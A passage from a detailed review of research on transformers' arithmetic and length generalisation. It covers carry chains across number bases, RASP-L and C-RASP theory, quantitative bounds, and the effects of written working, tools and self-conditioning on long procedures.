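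| 8 | 1/8 | 6 | 5,934 and 6,523 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 18 | 7,451 and 7,207 |

Models needed only about a fifteenth as many examples in base 6 as in base 8, even though inputs are longer in base 6. When 5n + 1 replaced 3n + 1, bases 10 and 20 became the easy ones and models needed about 10,000 examples in base 6, so base 6 has no general advantage. In bases 8 and 16, models trained on slightly too little data did worse as the longest run of carry-sensitive digits grew.

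Carries do not fully explain how many examples a model needs, because base 24 needed five times as many as base 6, although both have the same η₁. Gomezjurado Gonzalez suggests that the number of different digits may also matter. With enough data, the models reached almost perfect accuracy in every base, so carries affected how many examples they needed but not what they could eventually learn.

When two numbers are added in base b, a carry passes through any column whose digits add up to b − 1, so carry chains can occur in every base. With random digits, this happens in one column in b on average, so chains are much more common in small bases. In binary, a carry crosses all ten columns of a ten-digit sum in about one random pair in 2,000, compared with one in 2.2 billion in decimal. A random test in binary therefore covers long chains far better than a decimal test of the same length.

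### How small errors add up

As in long multiplication, random slips can make accuracy fall with length even if a model uses a correct method. If it slips independently with probability p at each of n steps, it gets the whole sum right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

With p = 0.01, accuracy is 86% at 15 steps, 50% at 69 and 37% at 100.

The risky steps may be only some of the columns. Bie and colleagues found that close-carry errors in leading models largely fit this formula when n counts only the close carries, which make up 19% of columns in random sums.

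A faulty procedure can also produce a smooth decline in accuracy. The one-column carry rule that Baeumel and colleagues describe fails at about 5% of columns in random sums, so its accuracy falls as sums get longer, much like that of a model that makes random errors in 5% of columns. The location of the errors can distinguish the two, because random errors occur in all kinds of columns, while the rule fails only where the column to the right adds up to 9.

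### A sharper drop than random slips would cause

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind Turing programs) tested whether the accuracy of finished models follows the formula. It used three repetitive tasks: replacing each letter with the next one in an alphabet, adding two numbers of equal length, and multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics. The models had no tools and usually received 100 problems of each length.

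If a model slips independently at a constant rate, the negative logarithm of its accuracy grows in proportion to length. In all 19 combinations of model and task, it grew faster than that. Hou and colleagues describe the results with the formula

accuracy = exp(−β₀ N α^(N−1))

where N is the length, β₀ is the basic error rate and α is the factor by which the error rate grows with each extra digit. If α is 1, errors are independent and the rate is constant. The fitted values lay between 1.003 and 1.10. Three other curves with two parameters fitted about as well, so the data do not favour this particular formula. The length at which accuracy fell to 50% hardly depended on the choice of curve. For addition, it was 344 digits for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 244 for Claude Sonnet 4, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 73 for Grok 4, all models from 2025.

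The paper calls the drop an "accuracy cliff", which suits some of the curves better than others. If the error rate were constant, accuracy would fall from 80% to 20% over a distance twice the length at which accuracy is 50%. In the experiments, that distance was between 0.61 and 1.55 times the 50% length.

Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different steps are not independent, but the fits rule out only independent errors at a constant rate. The errors could be independent but more likely at every step of a longer sum, perhaps because it is harder to find the right digit among 300 than among 30. A mixture of easy and hard problems cannot be the cause, since it would make the curve flatter rather than steeper. The length of the replies may have contributed, because each prompt contained ten problems, so a model adding 300-digit numbers had to write about 3,000 digits of answers in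 one reply.

Another of their experiments suggests that steps are less reliable in longer problems. When Gemini 2.5 Pro split the strings of quantum symbols into parts, its 50% length rose from about 80 to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. Splitting a problem doesn't change the number of steps, so it would not help if the error rate were constant. They did not try this with addition, where the model would also have to pass carries from one part to the next.

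How a study handles unfinished or unreadable replies can also change the shape of such a curve. Hou and colleagues left out up to 9% of replies, mostly to long problems, and found that counting them as wrong would shift the 50% lengths by at most 5%. The problem may be more serious in Dalton's study, which focuses on completed answers, because one model often failed to finish six-digit sums. Its accuracy on completed answers may therefore overstate its ability to add longer numbers.

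### Sums of thousands of digits

Some specialised models show no decline over the lengths tested. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a small network on 225 decimal sums of numbers with at most three digits. It made no errors at up to 2,450 digits, where the computer ran out of memory. A binary version trained on 20 sums reached 3,850 digits. The extrapolation ratios of 817 and 1,283 are lower bounds because the tests ended before the models failed. For multiplication, models trained on numbers of up to five digits reached 180 digits in decimal and 600 in binary.

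At each step, the network reads one symbol on a grid, writes one and moves by at most one cell. It learned by imitating the recorded moves of a program that does column addition, without access to the program's internal state. A longer sum only requires more of the same steps.

Random errors would have been obvious at these lengths, since a 2,450-digit sum takes about 12 million steps. If the network made one error every ten million steps, it would get only about 30% of such sums right. It got all 105 right, including five sums of random numbers and 100 sums of numbers made of one repeated digit, such as 777… + 444….

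Papazov and colleagues included the repeated digits because of failures in an earlier design, the Neural GPU. After training on binary numbers of up to 20 digits, its best versions could add random 2,000-digit numbers, but in later tests every version failed on some highly regular inputs with only a few digits.

Sums with repeated digits still don't test whether a model can pass a carry through a column that adds up to 9. All the columns of such a sum have the same digit total, so either every column starts a carry or none does. The follow-up paper, *Differentiable Exact Learning*, goes beyond testing by extracting explicit tables of rules from trained networks and proving that these rules work for inputs of any length. Its proofs for the networks themselves depend on further assumptions, which it supports with experiments.

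These results do not carry over directly to transformers. The recorded moves show the network which cell to visit next, which helps it a lot in lining up digits. According to the follow-up paper, the best transformer results reach two to seven times the training length, even with special formats and written working.

### The case against length tests

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, leaves length generalisation out of a set of tasks for comparing network designs, mainly because results vary with the random seed and the order of the training data. If results vary as much as they did across Zhou and colleagues' ten FIRE models, a comparison based on one run per design could easily favour the worse design.

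Allen-Zhu also warns that designs tuned for very long inputs may do worse at ordinary lengths, and argues that models can leave large sums to a calculator or a Python program. The paper's tasks instead test hard problems within the training range. In one task, a model has to follow a chain of up to 16 links, and the test uses chains of 8 and 16.

Repeated runs can deal with the instability, but length tests are still needed because tests within the training range cannot distinguish a general rule from one that works only up to a certain length. A model that had learned a separate method for each length of sum from 1 to 40 digits would pass every test in that range.

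There is evidence that transformers do learn somewhat like this. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, measured how many examples a network needs to learn each length separately and how many it needs to learn all the lengths together. They divide the sum of the separate figures by the joint figure:

κ = (N₂ + N₃ + … + N_L) / N_joint

If κ is above 1, training on one length helps with others. When a transformer wrote out its steps while adding lists of up to ten numbers modulo 5, κ was only 0.28, so learning all the lengths together took 3.6 times as many examples as learning them separately. Recurrent networks, which update a memory of fixed size after each item, had values well above 1 in the formats that suited them. Only the networks with high values also handled lists longer than those they had trained on.

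Another of their tasks was to tell whether a string of up to ten bits contains an odd number of ones. When training started with the shortest strings, a transformer that wrote out its steps needed 824 examples. With a fifth of the strings set aside for validation, about 816 training strings had fewer than ten bits, so the transformer succeeded only after seeing a few ten-bit strings. A recurrent network that gave a running answer after each bit needed seven examples, none longer than three bits.

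These experiments offer a way to compare designs without testing beyond the training lengths. However, κ also depends on lucky runs, because Ebrahimi and colleagues counted a number of examples as sufficient if any one of 15 training runs succeeded.

Allen-Zhu also argues that failures on large sums usually reflect too little practice and not a weakness in the design, and gives the example of Llama 3 70B getting 452352 + 547647 wrong. The correct answer is 999999, with every column adding up to 9. This happens in only about one in a million random pairs of six-digit numbers, and a single mistaken carry into the units column would change the answer to 1000000. Too little practice with such sums may well be the cause, but if Llama gets ordinary six-digit sums right, the problem is the carry pattern and not the length of the numbers.

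## Which tasks should a transformer be able to extend to longer inputs?

A model may fail on longer sums than it trained on because it memorised its examples or had too little practice. It may also fail because no transformer of fixed size can do the task at every length, or because training rarely finds one that can. In the last two cases, the failure is evidence about the architecture, not about memorisation. Dziri and colleagues took GPT-3's collapse on larger products as a sign that it matched fragments of its training data. This argument is weaker if any transformer would collapse there, however it had learned the smaller products. Since 2023, theorists have tried to predict, before anyone trains a model, which tasks transformers can extend to longer inputs.

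### Programs that a transformer can run

Hattie Zhou and colleagues (2023), who introduced index hints, trained a transformer to count in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* Given the numbers 2 and 5, the model had to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end marker. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it was almost perfect on sequences of 100. The method is to write the first number, keep adding 1 to the last number written, and stop at the second number. These steps don't depend on the length of the sequence, so a transformer can use the same weights for any length.

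They defined a small programming language, RASP-L, to describe such methods precisely. Each line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. A line can change every item of a sequence separately, for example by adding 1 to it, or combine two sequences item by item. It can also imitate attention by having each position select the earlier positions that meet some condition, such as holding the same symbol, and take the average, minimum or maximum of their values. The language has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Programs can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but they cannot calculate with positions, for example by halving them. A transformer that learned such calculations on 20 tokens would probably get them wrong on 50.

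They conjecture that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs if three conditions hold:

1. A single transformer can do the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can do it too.
3. The training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it and then fails on other inputs.

The idea behind this is that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their training data. "Shortest" here means shortest for a transformer, as one experiment shows. A model had to tell whether 20 bits were all ones, but in training, zeros appeared only among the first 15. It could have fit the training data while ignoring the last five bits, yet it detected zeros there every time. A single line of RASP-L searches the whole string for a zero, and leaving out the last five bits would take extra code.

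Hattie Zhou and colleagues found short programs for counting, sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying strings that have no repeated symbols. Transformers generalized to longer inputs on all four tasks. The researchers found no short program for ordinary addition, copying strings with repeated symbols, or parity (telling whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones). On addition and parity, models did no better than chance once the input was five tokens longer than in training.

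Ordinary addition is hard to extend to longer inputs for two reasons. Finding the digits in a column requires arithmetic on positions, which RASP-L forbids, and carries move from right to left, while the answer is written from left to right. For parity, the natural method is to go through the string and switch between "even" and "odd" at every 1, but this takes one step per bit. Counting the ones first does not help much, because a model cannot be expected to handle totals larger than any it has seen.

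Index hints remove the first obstacle to addition, and reversing the digits removes the second. The program then only has to match hint symbols and look back at the previous column. A program also exists for sums with hints in ordinary digit order, but it is much longer.

The team tested a prediction based on this difference, using 50-digit sums in which one carry crosses every column, as in 381 + 619 = 1000. With hints and reversed digits, most runs solved these sums perfectly after training on slightly more than 40 digits. With hints and ordinary order, models could solve longer random sums but not these. Random sums contain so few long carry chains that a simpler, faulty program fits them nearly as well. When the researchers made all chain lengths equally common in training, models with ordinary order began to solve the long chains too. These results are stronger evidence for the conjecture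 than the list of seven tasks, because the team used the conjecture to choose changes that would help.

The conjecture's main weakness is that "no short program" only means nobody has found one, and finding the shortest program for a task is probably infeasible in general. The conjecture also does not predict how far a model will extend a task.

### The ideal learner and C-RASP

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealised learner. The learner sees the correct output for every input of up to n/2 tokens. It picks the simplest, or very nearly the simplest, transformer that accepts up to n tokens and reproduces these outputs exactly. Simplicity here means few layers and attention heads, low numerical precision, small weights and little attention between distant positions. The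 learner repeats this for larger and larger n.

The theorem covers tasks that one fixed method can solve at every length, using positions only to look at nearby tokens or to follow a repeating pattern, such as odd and even places. For these tasks, once n is large enough, a learner that has seen inputs of up to n/2 tokens always chooses a method that is correct on inputs of up to n tokens. This holds because only finitely many methods are simple enough to be candidates, and each wrong one makes a mistake on some input. Once the learner has seen all those inputs, it can rule out every wrong method.

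To show which tasks qualify, Huang and colleagues use a language called C-RASP, whose main operation is counting. This program tells whether a string has more a's than b's:

`A = number of a's so far`

`B = number of b's so far`

`answer = (B < A) at the last position`

They prove that parity has no C-RASP program. They also prove that the theorem does not cover the addition of n-digit numbers, because too much information would have to pass from the first number to the rest of the sum. In the transformers they consider, the amount of information that can pass grows only with the logarithm of the input length, so doubling the length adds a constant number of bits. But specifying an n-digit number takes about 3.3n bits, so doubling its length doubles the number of bits needed. Writing the digits in reverse order does not change this.

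Carrying is a problem in itself. Each column can be labelled by the sum of its digits: b for 10 or more, e for 9, and a for 8 or less. Reading from the units, there is a final carry only if the last letter other than e is b. Huang and colleagues also prove that no C-RASP program can recognise this pattern. A transformer that had to report the final carry directly should therefore struggle with long runs of columns that sum to 9, even if the columns were already lined up. Writing the answer from the units avoids this problem.

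These proofs make the strong assumptions that a model trains on every short input and learns the simplest solution. In practice, models train on a sample of those inputs, and gradient descent may not find that solution. The theorem covers transformers with no position encoding or with a separate learned code for each position. Cho and colleagues reached 200 digits with position coupling, which gives the model information about columns that the theorem does not account for. The theorem also does not imply that a model must fail at twice the training length on a task outside the class.

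However, C-RASP predicted experimental results well. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of 17 simple string patterns and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalized to the longer inputs only on the 13 patterns that have programs.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether C-RASP can express any given regular language, so the answer no longer depends on someone finding a program. A regular language is a pattern, such as parity, that a machine with a fixed number of states can check in one pass. Two other regular languages look almost the same as each other: strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa, and strings built from ab and aabb. Transformers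 extended one to longer inputs but not the other, which earlier theories could not explain.

They tested the procedure on 125 languages, training on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect for languages in C-RASP and fell quickly for the others. The main results show the best run for each language, in a configuration chosen for its accuracy on the longest strings. The successes therefore show only that a transformer can generalize to longer strings, but the failures are stronger evidence because even the best runs failed.

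### How long must the training inputs be?

The theorem by Huang and colleagues promises success beyond some training length without saying what that length is. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first figures, for networks with one or two layers. Their argument replaces any long input with a short one on which two given models behave almost as before, for instance by keeping the proportions of the symbols the same. If the models agree on all short inputs, they must then nearly agree on the long one too. For one layer, the length needed is at most of the order of

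max( 2^(p/γ), L²Δ⁷|Σ|⁶τ² / ε² )

Here p is the numerical precision in bits, γ the smallest gap between attention scores, L a measure of the size of the weights, and |Σ| the number of different symbols. Δ and τ are the period and reach of the position information, and ε is the allowed error. Going from 2 symbols to 10 multiplies the second term by 5⁶, or 15,625. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, so it does not mean that decimal sums need training examples 15,625 times as long as binary ones.

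For deeper networks, no general formula of this kind is possible. A sufficient training length exists for each task, but Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no algorithm can calculate one from the size of a C-RASP program, even for programs with only two layers of counting. They turn any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a program that accepts a string only if the string encodes a solution. With a formula for the sufficient length, one could find out whether any given equation has a solution by testing all strings up to that length. Mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can do this.

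They show that if a transformer calculates with fixed precision throughout, as real hardware does, a sufficient length does exist and grows exponentially with the size of the program. Some tasks need strings that long.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, also assume fixed precision, and they ask how many training examples a model needs as well as how long they must be. For N random strings of up to K symbols, they show that with high probability the error rate on longer strings is at most

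ρB / (N · a(K)), where a(K) = P(Bin(K, 1/s) ≥ C)

In this formula, s is the number of different symbols, ρ is s/(s − 1), and B and C depend on the sizes of the trained model and of the smallest model that solves the task. Bin(K, 1/s) is the number of successes in K tries that each succeed with probability 1/s. If K is below C, a(K) is zero and no number of examples gives a guarantee. a(K) rises from s^(−C) at K = C to at least one half at K = sC. With two symbols and C = 20, doubling the length from 20 to 40 therefore cuts the number of examples needed by a factor of more than 500,000.

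One of Henry and colleagues' test tasks shows why a few long strings can be better training data than many short ones. The model has to tell whether all 15 letters of an alphabet have appeared. About one in 335,000 random 15-letter strings contains all of them, compared with about 92% of random 75-letter strings. In experiments with ordinary training, longer strings greatly reduced the number of examples needed on this task and two others. Henry and colleagues kept only runs with perfect training accuracy, and their theory leaves out most position encodings and gives no realistic figures for particular tasks.

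The saving would probably be much smaller for addition. Going from 10 to 20 digits raises the expected number of carries that cross at least four further columns from 0.27 to 0.72 per 1,000 random sums, but also doubles the amount of text. Deliberately building sums with long carry chains, as Hattie Zhou's team did, is far more efficient.

### Seven theories on the same tasks

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (October 2026), Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson compared seven theories on 19 tasks, including binary addition, parity, matching brackets and finding paths in networks. They worked out whether each task is easy or hard under each theory, adding new proofs where necessary, and then ran three experiments.

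To test length generalisation, they trained each model on problems of sizes 8 to 32 and tested it on sizes up to 256. They tried three model sizes with nine position encodings, and trained each of the 27 combinations with five random seeds. A task gets credit for the largest size at which a single trained model scores above 90% on that size and every smaller one tested, so results from different models that are each good at one length can't be combined. They adjusted scores for guessing with the formula (a − b) / (1 − b), where a is the model's accuracy and b is the accuracy of guessing. On a yes-or-no task, a model therefore needs more than 95% correct answers to score above 90%. Binary addition needs no adjustment, because every digit has to be right.

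The other experiments tested whether a small transformer can learn each size separately, and how well five finished language models handle sizes up to 128 without written reasoning. The table shows how often each theory was right. The last row is a baseline that shows how often calling every task hard would have been right.

| Theory | What it takes a transformer to be | Learning each size | Extending to 256 | Finished models |
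|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | Attention that picks out one earlier position | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC⁰ | A circuit of fixed depth with AND, OR and NOT | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC⁰ | The same, with gates that compare a sum to a threshold | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | A program that counts earlier symbols | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
| MPC | Many machines exchanging limited messages | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
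| BAPO | A limited flow of information from earlier to later text | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | A learner that struggles if single bits often change the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| Always "hard" | – | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

Of the theories with predictions for all the length tests, only C-RASP did better than predicting that every task is hard. It made three mistakes. It wrongly predicted that two bracket-matching tasks with limited nesting would be easy. The third mistake was on a task in which the model finds an earlier copy of the current symbol and reports what followed it. C-RASP predicted that this would be hard because C-RASP can only count, but models succeeded with five of the 27 combinations.

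The test is lenient because it requires only one success among 135 models. Only one model reached size 256 when matching a single type of bracket with unlimited nesting. Results also depended heavily on the position encoding, and no encoding worked for every task. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (Han, Chai and Wang, 2026) explains part of this for a single attention head, but its main theorem excludes addition.

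C-RASP correctly predicted failure on binary addition and parity, though perhaps for the wrong reason. Small transformers could not reliably learn binary addition even at the larger training sizes. Their accuracy rose with more data and varied widely between seeds, which suggests that the network could represent a solution but training failed to find it. On parity with eight bits and 65,536 training examples, models got only 50% to 59% of the training examples right, although there are only 256 different strings of eight bits. The models therefore failed to learn parity well before length could matter. Altabaa and colleagues think that the sensitivity theory comes closest to explaining this failure, because flipping any one bit changes the parity.

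None of the theories predicted the finished models well. Without written reasoning, these models reliably solved only two tasks: checking whether a list contains a certain item and whether a network contains a certain link. They failed on long lists when asked which of two symbols was more common. Small transformers learned this task and extended it to size 256, so the architecture cannot be the reason for the failure. A benchmark designer could include the task as a control. If a finished model fails on both this task and long sums, its training or tokenization may explain both failures.

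### Taking more steps

C-RASP cannot express parity in one step, but it can when the model writes intermediate steps. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple method. The model alternates between writing E (even) and O (odd), and stops when it has written one more letter than there are ones in the input. For 1101 it writes E O E O, and the last letter is the answer. C-RASP can express this method because each step only requires looking at the previous letter and comparing two counts.

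Hattie Zhou's team had already used written steps with index hints for parity. All their models trained on inputs of up to 40 bits had perfect accuracy on 50-bit inputs. But the steps have to suit a transformer. Models became worse at finding the most frequent symbol when the team added steps that seem natural to people but have no short RASP-L program.

Kraus and colleagues also prove that written steps do not make every task extendable. With a fixed set of symbols and the usual position encodings, length generalisation is guaranteed at most for tasks in TC⁰, the class of threshold circuits in the table. This class includes addition and parity, but probably not tracking five objects through a long series of rearrangements.

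This limit disappears if the number of symbols can grow with the problem. The model then gives every place in its working memory a unique marker, or signpost. It also records changes instead of current values. If a place started at 0 and the model has recorded more changes from 0 to 1 than from 1 to 0, its value must now be 1. The model can work this out by counting, without locating the latest change. Kraus and colleagues prove that an idealised transformer using both methods can learn to imitate any computer program and extend it to longer inputs. Their proof builds on an extension of C-RASP from *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026).

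Index hints are also signposts, so this result helps explain why they work and why a model with a fixed list of hint symbols can only extend to inputs of limited length.

A looped transformer takes extra steps without writing them down by running the same layers several times. The number of repetitions can grow with the input, which avoids RASP-L's ban on loops. Yang, Veseli and colleagues cite proofs that a transformer can express every regular language, including parity, if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. These proofs do not show that training will find such a solution. The model must also stop after the right number of repetitions. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* addresses this stopping problem. McLeish and colleagues' best addition models also reused their layers, but similar models that did not reuse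 layers already solved most of the longer sums.

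## Should the model be allowed to write out its working or use a calculator?

Written steps can bring a task such as parity within a transformer's reach, so a model may fail a test that forbids them and pass the same test when it may write them. A calculator changes the result again. The product 62 × 79 = 4898 shows what each condition tests:

| Condition | What the model writes | What it has to do | Possible mistake |
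|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4898 | Calculate inside the network, with a fixed number of layers for each token | A wrong digit, with no sign of where the error arose |
| Written working | 9 × 62 = 558, 70 × 62 = 4340, 558 + 4340 = 4898 | Carry out a procedure over several steps | A slip in one step |
| Tool | `print(62 * 79)`, then 4898 | Recognise that a calculation is needed, pass on the right numbers and copy the result | Sending 62 × 97 |

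*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) gave this problem to Qwen3-8B and asked for long multiplication in a fixed layout. The model got both partial products right but added them incorrectly, getting 4858. Its working shows that it followed the right procedure and made a mistake only in the addition, whereas an answer-only test would have recorded just a wrong product. An early name for such working is a "scratchpad", from *Show Your Work* (Nye et al., 2021).

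With a calculator, a 200-digit product is barely harder than a two-digit one, so the score mainly reflects whether the model calls the tool and copies the digits correctly. Of the models Bie and colleagues tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution stayed close to 100% as sums got longer, because it usually ran a short Python script.

### The same models with and without working

To enforce the answer-only condition, *Close enough?* gave the model only the problem and an equals sign, and let it write at most ten tokens. That was enough for a seven-digit product, the longest in the test, but not for any working. Qwen3.5-2B got 67% of products right when neither number had more than two digits, and 27% when both had three. Gemma 4 E2B fell from 40% on two-digit by two-digit products to 3% on three-digit by three-digit ones.

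Much larger models also depend heavily on working. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared their highest reasoning setting with their lowest. An answer counted as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right:

| Model | Addition, lowest | Addition, highest | Multiplication, lowest | Multiplication, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
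| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 84.0% | 13.6% | 27.8% |

At the lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5 was among the worst of these models at multiplication, but at the highest it was by far the best. A model's rank at one setting therefore doesn't reliably predict its rank at the other. The lowest setting for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was "minimal", not "none", so they may still have done some hidden working.

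Newer models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, have replaced all five. Gemini 3.1 Pro's long replies may explain much of its lead in the tests by Balter and colleagues.

### Why small transformers fail at four-digit multiplication

Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network from scratch on four-digit multiplication. It failed after ordinary training but learned the task when the training data at first included written steps. A 12-layer network also failed after ordinary training. These results apply only to small models trained on nothing but multiplication.

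The successful method is called implicit chain of thought. For 8331 × 5015, the working in the training data consists of the partial products and running sums (shown here in ordinary digit order):

`41655 + 83310 (124965) + 0 (124965) + 41655000`

After each pass through the 80,800 training examples, the researchers deleted eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. Training took 13 passes.

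Bai and colleagues trace the difference to the middle digits. The last digit of the answer depends on multiplying one pair of digits, but the fourth from the right depends directly on four pairs and indirectly, through carries, on six more. The network with ordinary training soon learned the last two digits and the first, and later the third from the right, but it never mastered the other four. It got about 81% of digits right, but less than 1% of whole answers. If its mistakes had fallen on digits at random, about 18% of its eight-digit answers would have been entirely right.

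In the successful network, attention in the first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier tokens. The second layer then retrieves the information used to compute the next digit. A linear formula could recover the running total for each column (its digit products plus the incoming carry) much more accurately from this network's internal activity than from the other network's.

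To test this explanation, the researchers also trained a new network to predict each column's running total from two of its attention heads. The network reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps, which is good evidence that the running totals were what had been missing. However, both successful methods supplied intermediate results during training, so neither network learned multiplication from questions and answers alone.

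The failure is not a general limit of transformers either. Bai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a two-billion-parameter model levelled off at 95% accuracy, and the small transformer that Satariyan and colleagues trained solved most products once there were spaces between the digits.

In *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, Wei (2026) argues that the need to connect distant digits comes from writing the numbers in a row. Wei places the product of every pair of binary digits in a grid. At each step, the values move diagonally towards one edge, where a carry passes to the neighbouring cell, so every operation involves only adjacent cells. A network with 321 parameters learned this rule from numbers of two to six bits, then multiplied 4,096-bit numbers, about 683 times the longest training length, correctly in every test. A small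 transformer learned single steps on the same grid perfectly but failed when it had to repeat them on larger grids.

The grid makes the task much easier because it already contains all the digit products in the right places. Training also showed the network the correct result of each step, so it only had to learn to move values, add them and carry. Wei's result supports the view that multiplication is easy when broken into a long series of small, local steps. This is compatible with the explanation by Bai and colleagues, who studied a network that reads a row of digits and has only two layers to combine them.

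### How long can a model follow a procedure?

When a model is allowed to write out its working, a long problem tests whether it can keep following a procedure without making a mistake. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate this ability with a task that doesn't require the model to make a plan or know any facts. Their prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number from −99 to 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. Every turn names one or more words, and the model has to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. If "apple" is 37 and "stone" is −52, the total goes from 0 to 37 and then to −15.

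If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% raises the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing correctly from 69 to 693. A gain of less than one percentage point on one-step problems can therefore mean that the model solves problems ten times as long with the same reliability.

In the experiments, however, accuracy per step fell over successive turns. With one word per turn and no written working, all but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A turn counted as correct if the total changed by the right amount, so the decline was not simply the result of an early error making every later total wrong.

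To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier part of the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect when the history had no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to produce likely continuations of text will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models handled long conversations better but were just as prone to self-conditioning.

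The scoring may exaggerate it a little. A model that noticed an old mistake and went back to the true total would count as wrong, because its total would change by the wrong amount. But to do this, the model would have to add up as many as 100 numbers without written working, so it probably didn't happen often.

Qwen3 models that reason before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their training may have taught them to aim for correct results instead of likely text. Another possible reason is that the software removed their reasoning from earlier turns, so they approached each turn afresh. Deleting old turns also helped models that did not reason before answering.

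Sinha and colleagues also measured how many numbers a model could add in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without writing out their working, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, Grok 4 reached 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 (all 2025 models). A model can add numbers in groups and combine the subtotals, so adding 2,176 numbers does not necessarily take 2,176 dependent steps. A carry chain gives the model less freedom to do this, because each carry depends on the column before.

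### A tool that only reads

A tool does not have to do the arithmetic. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) gave each model pointers into the problem text and its own working. The model could create a pointer, move it one place left or right, and read the symbol there, but it had to do all the arithmetic itself.

Malach and colleagues focused mainly on networks such as Mamba, which compress all their previous input into a fixed-size memory that cannot hold arbitrarily long numbers. They prove that such a network must fail on long enough problems even if it writes out its working or makes a single tool call. This limit disappears if the network can call the tool any number of times.

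They trained the models to multiply numbers of up to 10 digits by numbers of one or two digits, and tested them on up to 1,000 digits. The table shows the longest first number at which accuracy was above 5%:

| Model | Times a one-digit number | Times a two-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 1,000 digits (100%) | 1,000 digits (100%) |
| LSTM and GRU, two older designs with fixed memory | 500 digits (100%) | 100 digits (100%) |
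| Pythia, a transformer | 20 digits (79%) | 14 digits (12%) |
| Mistral, a transformer that attends only to recent text | 13 digits (25%) | 20 digits (33%) |

After training on 5-digit addition, Mamba could add 1,000-digit numbers in the test when it wrote out its working and called the tool more than once. Models that had no written working, no tool or only one tool call did not get far beyond the lengths they were trained on.

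The training data contained every command and intermediate step, so the result shows that Mamba could learn a demonstrated routine and repeat it a hundred times longer than in training, but not that it could find the routine itself. The second number also never had more than two digits, so the work grew in proportion to the length of the first number, rather than with the square of the length as it would if both numbers got longer. The transformers may have failed because the record of commands and steps became far longer than any in their training.

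### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about written working concerns *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that a program can make larger and check move by move. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In another puzzle, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

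The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. They had no tools, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds scored close to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they started to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models had not learned to reason in a general way.

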